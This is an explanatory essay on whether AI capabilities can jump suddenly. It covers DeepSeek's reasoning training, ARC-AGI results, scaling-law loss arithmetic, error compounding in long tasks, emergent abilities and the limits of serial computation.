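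The starting score of 15.6% makes the gain look larger than it was, because DeepSeek had already improved the same language model in more conventional ways. That version, DeepSeek-V3, scored 39.2%. Comparing the two also shows how unevenly the benefits spread:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
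| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |

R1-Zero was much better at mathematics and science but hardly better at repairing software, and much worse at following instructions. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The finished model, R1, recovered most of these losses through further training stages that included ordinary examples and rewards for helpfulness. The simple method produced the sudden gain in mathematics, but a broadly useful model also needed several other kinds of training.

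Having seen the test questions does not fully explain the gain. On the 2025 edition of the mathematics competition, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning at length also helped somewhat in the humanities and social sciences, which surprised DeepSeek's researchers.

### Why the starting model mattered

The same training failed on some weaker models. Guo and colleagues first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which made no meaningful progress on the mathematics competition. The models' answers grew longer but became repetitive. The method began to work with models of 32 billion weights and more.

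The scoring formula suggests one reason. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. For a model that solves a given problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

A model that has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the starting score in DeepSeek's experiment, has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is only 1.6%, so nearly all the computation would be wasted. A model that almost never succeeds has very little to learn from, though real problems vary in difficulty and a weak model could start with easier ones.

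A model's size may matter less than what it has already been trained on. The team later had more success with a 7-billion-weight model designed for mathematics. It scored 22.3% after reasoning training, while a conventionally trained version scored 7.9%. The model predates o1, so it could not have learned from the written working of earlier reasoning models. DeepSeek's main model might have gained some of its skill that way, since its training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models.

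Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Reasoning training taught models to make good use of extra compute, which had previously brought little benefit. When GPT-4o answered each question in the 2024 mathematics competition 64 times and submitted its most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

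A cheap change produced a large gain, but only because developers had already spent enormous sums on the base model. Someone who tried the same method on a 2019 language model would probably have seen little improvement and might have given up. The transformer's advantage also depends on scale.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an August 2025 finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Epoch's April 2026 study tested whether progress had also accelerated.

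The study used four measures. One combined the results of many benchmarks, and another combined several mathematics tests. The third, from METR, was how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The fourth used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure and checked how well they predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. It repeated the test after adding each new result. This is a better check than comparing how well the curves fit the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

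On every measure except WeirdML, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. At that rate, two years of progress would equal four to six years at the old pace, in addition to the first jump. Grace noticed the same combination of a jump and a lasting change of pace in many older technologies.

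The evidence for a separate jump is weaker than the evidence for faster progress. On any single measure, several curves that bend upwards without a break predicted the results about as well as curves with one. The change is also hard to attribute to one method, because within a few months developers introduced written reasoning, used much more reinforcement learning and let models use more compute on each answer. A steeper trend could reflect rapidly growing spending on all of these.

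The three measures that sped up also mainly test mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a real change. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a large gain in some important skills than of a jump in general intelligence.

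### Small networks that solve puzzles

Reasoning training still needed a very large language model. In 2025 two much smaller networks did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a series of tests meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles fairly easy, but in the four years to early 2024 the best score on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, rose only to 33%.

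In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had 27 million weights, about 1/25,000 as many as DeepSeek-R1. They reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 tasks. The model has two small networks, one of which updates its result more often than the other, a design loosely inspired by the different speeds at which the brain works. The model also feeds its result back in to improve it, for up to 16 rounds.

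ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32%, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 2%. ARC Prize also removed or replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. Replacing the two-speed design, which had attracted most of the attention, with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score only from 39.0% to 35.7%. Having the model refine its answers repeatedly raised the score from 19% to 39%. Most of the model's success came from training on the particular tasks it would face in the test, and training on other tasks helped little.

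*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a later study, found that a version with only the faster network did about as well as the original. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also found no clear benefit from the hierarchy, although repeated processing was necessary for solving hard Sudoku puzzles. If the original result had been the start of a much larger advance, researchers who relied on the published explanation would have focused on the wrong part of the design.

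*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design further with the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with up to 7 million weights. The network stores a current answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the process. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best language models, scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2 despite using a great deal of compute.

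One change to the training procedure raised the network's score on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau adjusted the weights using the whole of each cycle, instead of only the last step as the earlier model had. Making the network deeper lowered the score to 79.5%, probably because a larger network memorises its few training examples more easily.

Further simplification has brought smaller gains. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, November 2026) replaced the separate answer and notes with a single store of information. Jolicoeur-Martineau had tried this and seen the Sudoku score fall to 71.9%, but Glass and colleagues avoided the loss with three adjustments to how the store changes and how the network reads an answer from it. Their version added 5.4 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2. They also list more than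 a dozen other successors, most of them tested mainly on puzzles. None can write software or answer a question about history, so the gain has stayed very narrow.

### The ARC-AGI record and general models

The small networks' lead over language models was brief. ARC Prize reported in December 2025, two months after the Tiny Recursive Model appeared, that general models had already gone far beyond it on ARC-AGI-2:

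| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| October 2025 | Tiny Recursive Model | 8% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software that repeatedly refines its answers | 54% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

The latest figure comes from ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by François Chollet and colleagues.

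Progress was faster still on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments that a player has to explore and figure out. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

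No single public change explains the rise from under 1% to more than 70% in eight months, though it looks like the effect of a breakthrough. The companies have not published enough about how they built these models for outsiders to remove one component and measure how much performance drops, as ARC Prize did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. New models usually differ from old ones in their training text, practice tasks, size and use of compute all at once. Two rival companies also reached high scores in the same month, which would be a strange coincidence if one private discovery were responsible.

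The test setup also affects scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, nearly 30 points more than with the standard setup. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles once the benchmark became well known. ARC Prize found signs of this in 2025 with earlier versions of the benchmark. Such training could raise a score quickly without an equal gain on unrelated problems, although ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because models have to explore each environment afresh.

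## Whether small gains in accuracy bring large gains in ability

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by about 70 percentage points in eight months. A language model's loss, the measure of error that the main stage of training directly reduces, has often changed by only a few percent in a year. If a few percent less error can make a failing model succeed at a job, a modest improvement could cause a large jump in ability.

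### How little loss falls

In the scaling law L = E + A × C^(−a), the loss, L, consists of the floor, E, and an avoidable part that shrinks as compute grows. The curve behind the Chinchilla correction puts E at 1.69 and, for a well-divided training budget, implies an exponent of about 0.15. It gives Chinchilla itself an avoidable loss of 0.247. Ten times the compute would multiply that by 10^(−0.15), or 0.708:

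Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.247 = 1.937

ten times the compute: 1.69 + 0.247 × 0.708 = 1.865

The total loss falls by less than 4%. The geometric average of the probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Halving the avoidable loss would take about 100 times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth would take about 4.6 million times. In 2020, Jared Kaplan's team at OpenAI fitted a curve with no floor and an exponent of only 0.05. On that curve, ten times the compute removes 11% of the loss, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

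Even one of the tenfold algorithmic gains that Amodei called occasional would therefore have lowered Chinchilla's loss by less than 4%.

### The floor, the data and the cost

Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data and estimated it at 1.82, which would leave Chinchilla an avoidable loss of about 0.16. Even if the avoidable loss is small, there could be much ability left to gain, because hard passages are rare. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on following a difficult proof, and a model's loss on those tokens is 3. If the model learns to predict them perfectly, its average loss falls by only 0.0003.

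Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text exist, twenty times what Meta used to train Llama 3, and that developers would use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on new text. Developers can also train on model-written text and on problems with checkable answers, so a shortage of human text would probably slow scaling but not end it.

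Cost is a harder limit. If a training run costs $100 million, halving its avoidable loss through scale alone would cost about $10 billion, and halving it again about $1 trillion. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains a method by Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu that turns this into a forecast. A judge reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge gains evidence at an average rate of L − E per token, so the number of tokens needed to become ten-to-one confident is about:

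ln 10 ÷ (L − E)

Chinchilla can keep up an imitation of human writing for 9 tokens, and with ten times the compute it would manage 13. Keeping it up for a whole scientific paper would require a tiny avoidable loss, and Liu estimated that a GPT scaled up to do this would cost about 200 years of global economic output. Less than three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Liu's calculation assumed that a model only learns to predict text and that algorithms stay the same. It also measured how well a model passes for human, which is a much stricter requirement than writing something true and useful.

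Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes from figures OpenAI published in November that loss is still falling at the leading companies as of late 2026. He would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute. They are plotted against dates, so readers can't tell whether loss fell because OpenAI found better methods or because it spent more.

### Errors in long tasks

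A small change in accuracy can have a large effect on a task with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to give the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

ln s ÷ ln p

| Accuracy per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
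|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points but cuts errors to a tenth. The length in the last column is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors only doubles the length. Suppose errors per step fell in proportion to avoidable loss. Ten times the compute would then make the feasible tasks about 41% longer, and going from 99% to 99.9% would take 4.6 million times the compute. The first tenfold increase in compute would raise success at 1,000 steps nineteenfold, but only from 0.004% to 0.08%.

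By this arithmetic, a small algorithmic gain produces a large jump in ability only if the new method cuts errors much faster than it cuts loss. Reasoning training seems to have done this.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it is given one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models, which had between 4 and 32 billion weights, made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error. Larger models went considerably longer without an error than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could also do a single step.

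The models also became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of each model's earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, even at more than 200 billion weights. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

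In a second test, the researchers gave each model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The longest list was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of steps and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 99.95%. That difference would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, but it let GPT-5 add up a list about five times as long.

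DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1 completed more than 100. Both came from the same base model, and the first round of reasoning training cost little compared with training that base model. Part of the gain came from writing out the working, which also helps models without reasoning training.

Adding up numbers is much simpler than most real work. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because the number and difficulty of the steps in those tasks depend on the plan. Their score also gives no credit to a model that makes a mistake and later corrects it.

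### What error correction changes

Most people make mistakes all day and still finish their work, because they notice many of the mistakes. If a model finds and repairs a fraction c of its errors before they do any harm, its effective error rate is:

(1 − p) × (1 − c)

Checking for errors and repairing them can substitute for better accuracy per step. A model that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its errors completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time, the same rate as a model that gets 99.9% of steps right and repairs none of its errors.

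An outside checker can also catch a model's mistakes. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17.4 million lines. A model with a 99.9999% chance of getting each line right would have had about one chance in 36 million of writing them all without a mistake. The program Lean checks every step, so Claude's errors didn't matter as long as it could fix them.

Good checking also reduces the effect of a small gain in accuracy. If a checker catches every error, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts the share of steps that need redoing from 1% to 0.1%. Without a checker, the same gain can turn almost certain failure on a long task into a fair chance of success. Sudden gains in ability from accuracy alone are therefore most likely in work where mistakes are hard to notice or undo.

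There can still be a threshold in repairing errors, because repairs can cause new ones. If each repair causes r new errors on average, and r is less than 1, one original error leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − r) repairs, which rises steeply as r approaches 1. If r is 1 or more, the work may never end. A programmer who breaks something with nearly every fix is in this position, and a slight improvement would let her finish. In practice she could start again or ask for help, which makes the threshold less sharp.

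Another way to correct errors is to repeat the work. If a model makes independent errors on 1% of steps, doing each step three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate to about 0.03% and raise the chance of getting 1,000 steps right to 74%. Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains from majority voting, as one would expect if a model tends to repeat the same mistakes.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

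In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion weights, and then improved quickly. If abilities do appear this way, an algorithm that moved a model slightly past the threshold could cause an unexpected jump.

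Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer has five tokens and counts only when all five are right, the score is roughly the fifth power of the accuracy per token:

| Accuracy per token | Share of five-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the three researchers rescored GPT-3's sums by how many characters were wrong, the jumps largely disappeared. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks just by choosing a similar scoring method.

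The reply shows that many jumps were predictable in principle, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant. A bank, for example, can't use a sum with one wrong digit. The same formula applies to long tasks, where the difference between finishing and failing is clearly real. The reply does show that a score can jump without anything new happening inside the model.

Later findings are mixed. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tests. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that models given extra training on a task began to succeed at it at a smaller scale. The researchers used this to predict when models with up to four times the compute would succeed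 without the extra training. An ability that seems to appear suddenly may therefore be detectable earlier with the right test.

Scores on ordinary tests also rise fastest in the middle of the range. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, went from 32.4% for GPT-2 and 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4, then only to 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Guessing gives 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes the same shape in charts of scores against compute, where an apparently straight line turns out to be the middle of an S-curve when the chart covers a wider range. A sudden rise on one test may only mean that most of its questions are about equally hard.

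Lower loss doesn't even guarantee more correct answers. Suppose one model always gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 51%. It is right every time if it picks the likelier answer, and its loss is 0.67. Another model gives the right answer 99% on four questions out of five and 40% on the fifth. Its loss is only 0.19, but it is wrong a fifth of the time. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) contains a general proof that choosing the model with the lower loss will not always select the more accurate one. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.)

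### Differences among people

People's brains vary far less than their achievements, and some researchers take this as evidence that small differences in a mind can have large effects. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, which would mean size accounts for about 9% of the variation in IQ. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies and found a slightly lower correlation, 0.24. Childhood nutrition and illness could explain part of the link. Yudkowsky points out that a brain 25% larger than average can't be enough for superintelligence, since some people already have brains that large. John von Neumann was many times as productive as an average scientist of his day, but his brain wasn't even twice the normal size, so something other than size explains the difference in productivity.

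*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes a stronger argument, using Albert Einstein as its example. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion, introduced special relativity and derived E = mc². The essay argues that he was only slightly better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, and that his brain didn't need three times as much training as theirs. It compares someone 6.4 standard deviations above the mean with someone at 5.4. If ability follows a bell curve, about 270 of the eight billion people alive today would be above 5.4, and probably no more than one above 6.4.

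Some readers objected that science rewards whoever gets there first. A physicist who needs ten years for a discovery gets all the credit over one who needs eleven, so a 10% difference looks enormous in the record. Others thought Einstein's advantage lay more in creativity and a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas than in raw brainpower. Max Planck, for example, had introduced quantised energy before Einstein but did not take the idea as far.

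Small advantages can also multiply. In 1957 William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, suggested that publishing a scientific paper depends on about eight separate abilities, such as finding a good problem and knowing when to stop. If output is the product of all eight, someone who is 50% better at each will produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). This fits the many-parts view of intelligence, but it also means a change that slightly improved every part could have a large effect.

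Whether any of this carries over to AI depends on why such people are rare. One reader of the essay suggested that evolution never selected for abstract physics, so slight changes to a human brain can still make a person much better at it. Developers already tune their models for abstract reasoning, which leaves less to gain. Another reader replied that someone could still cause a surprise by tuning a model for a task no one had thought of.

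Greenblatt estimates that once AI matches the best people, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability. If the gap between a great physics professor and Einstein is one standard deviation, closing it would take roughly 7 times as much effective compute (10^(1 ÷ 1.2)). Some single algorithms have brought larger gains than that, so on this estimate one new algorithm could raise an AI from the professor's level to Einstein's.

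Greenblatt defended the figure partly by comparison with Go. AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. He estimated this gain at 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the compute, or about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. He warned that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and he settled on 2 to 4 for Go. At those rates, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, about 5.5 standard deviations, takes 25 to 560 times the compute. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, it takes about 38,000 times. He had no direct measurement for general ability, so choosing between these rates is largely a matter of judgment.

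### Prediction error as a yardstick

The relation between loss and ability became a practical question for AI companies in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use loss to compare their models and to agree on shared safety limits. He thinks most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a system to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. This is close to the view that the simple core of intelligence already exists and people are still improving it. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

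Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models on unseen private code, measured before their later training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. If loss is the right measure, ten percentage points separate GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, from a model that solves open mathematical problems.

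Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan led OpenAI's early work on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's internal index of capability shows how much that can be. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report its scores for GPT-4o and two reasoning models. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, adds GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training:

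| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss only about 3% lower, so loss measures something that matters. But o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, so tracking loss alone would have missed one of the largest gains of recent years. Kaplan also warned that limiting only loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

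The same thing happened over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training. Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If a new method splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well overall will have about 11% higher loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, since OpenAI says it had little unseen code to test on.

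*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these figures are right, nine months at the new rate equal more than five years at the old one, which puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. That is below the ten-year threshold for a rare discontinuity, and the gain came through a series of models. OpenAI has not published the cause, so outsiders can't tell whether one algorithm was responsible.

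Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress doesn't show up as lower loss. He compared reasoning models from different dates that had the same loss and whose weights anyone can download. Their scores on an index of many tests rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web pages. By this estimate, if loss stopped falling, progress would slow by half at most, though Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

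Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace since February, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. Researchers can forecast loss fairly well, but Yudkowsky said in a comment Mowshowitz quotes that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the loss curve.

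## What faster hardware and longer serial computation would add

A better algorithm changes what a model computes, whereas a faster chip can run the same model with the same loss and test scores and deliver its answers sooner. Whether that counts as greater intelligence depends partly on whether there is a deadline. A chess player who needs an hour to find the best move will lose on time to one who finds it in a minute, although they would play equally well with unlimited time. Speed also lets a mind take more steps before it has to answer, and some problems need many steps in a row.

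### More minds, faster minds and better minds

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could far exceed a human one. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a human mind running 10,000 times faster than normal, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He thought any of the three could eventually build the other two, but that in practice only a quality superintelligence could solve some problems directly.

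Given a fixed amount of computing power, Yudkowsky would likewise make minds larger, faster or better designed before adding more of the same kind. If numbers mattered most, he argues, ten chimpanzees should be able to replace one human thinker. He expects speed to matter much less than design, since humans dominate the Earth without having the fastest neurons. Hanson, whose economic model of simulated human minds left out improvements in their size, speed and design, replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean it is negligible.

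Garry Kasparov's 1999 internet chess game against "the World" is one piece of evidence about how much adding people helps. More than 50,000 people took part at some point, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. Yudkowsky thinks the team played far better than its best members could have alone, so adding people did help. But Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. The example is weaker than it looks, because many voters had little skill and Kasparov was reading the team's online discussion.

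Yudkowsky also thinks that science has advanced at a roughly constant pace while the number of scientists has grown enormously. New discoveries may be getting harder to make, each may have to wait for the one before it, or scientific institutions may waste most of the extra effort. The first two explanations would limit a large group of AIs as much as a large group of people, but the third might not. Copies of an AI also all start with the skills of the best one, an advantage that Kasparov's opponents lacked.

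### A hundred steps a second

Yudkowsky thinks of time as a supply of serial depth, the number of steps that can happen one after another. The brain has little serial depth per second. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons fire only about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second, such as recognising a face, can involve at most about 100 steps in a row. This limit is known as the hundred-step rule, and it holds even though billions of neurons can work on each step.

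Yudkowsky calculates that a conversation lasting 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about 10¹² remarks. An ordinary processor running at three billion steps a second performs that many steps in under six minutes. The comparison exaggerates the processor's advantage, because one of its steps may be a single multiplication, while even a simple remark takes billions of neurons several seconds. But it does show that a computer can carry out far longer chains of simple operations than a brain or a civilisation can.

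Hardware progress has done little to lengthen these chains of serial steps since about 2004. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second that year, and its fastest in 2024 reached 6.2 billion. Chips have improved mainly by doing more operations at once, so a chip with twice the compute usually does twice as many in parallel.

### Why more processors are not always a substitute

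Two quantities determine how much a computation can gain from extra processors. Its work, W, is the total number of steps. Its depth, D, is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. With p processors, the time it takes is at least the larger of W ÷ p and D, and with good planning it is at most:

W ÷ p + D

Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions but has a depth of only 20, because a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand processors could each add a thousand numbers in 999 steps and then combine their totals in ten more. But if every step depends on the previous result, a million steps take as long on a thousand processors as on one.

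A processor a thousand times as fast can do the work of a thousand slow ones, given enough memory, by running one step of each in turn. The reverse is true only if the work can be divided into parts that run at the same time. So if two computers perform the same number of operations per second, the one with fewer, faster processors can do everything the other can in the same time, and sometimes more.

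Computer scientists call a problem inherently serial if no efficient parallel method can solve it. A parallel method is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and its number of processors grows no faster than a power of the size. For a problem of size one million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so a method whose steps grow as the square of the logarithm would take roughly 400 steps. It is very widely accepted, but not proved, that some problems a single processor can solve quickly are inherently serial.

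Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, give the example of Rule 110, a procedure for turning one row of zeros and ones into the next. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Starting from a single 1, with zeros beyond both edges, the rule gives:

| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
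| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |

Eight processors could work out all eight cells of a row at once, but they would need the previous row first. Some rules allow a shortcut. If each cell copied its right-hand neighbour, row one million would be the first row moved a million places to the left. Nobody knows a general shortcut for Rule 110. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that an efficient parallel method for predicting Rule 110 would provide an efficient parallel method for every problem that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time.

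Liu and colleagues argue that simulating colliding particles, making a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial. They acknowledge that this applies to the hardest cases. A parallel method may solve most cases in practice, or give a good enough approximation.

### How written working deepens a transformer

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however hard the question, and each layer processes all the text in parallel. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so one pass through it takes about as many sequential steps as the hundred-step rule allows a brain in one second. But if the model writes out its working, each new token goes back in at the first layer and passes through all the layers again. With ten thousand tokens of working, a 96-layer model can carry out nearly a million sequential steps.

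How much this adds depends on the length of the working, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*:

| Steps of working for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Also anything a machine with a fixed set of internal states can do in one reading |
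| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is a power of n |

A transformer that does little or no working cannot reliably tell whether one-way roads lead from one town to another on a large enough map, but it can with enough working. The negative results depend on unproved but standard conjectures about which kinds of problem are harder. The positive results assume a slightly modified transformer with idealised attention, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that the number of steps in the last row would probably be impractical for a large model.

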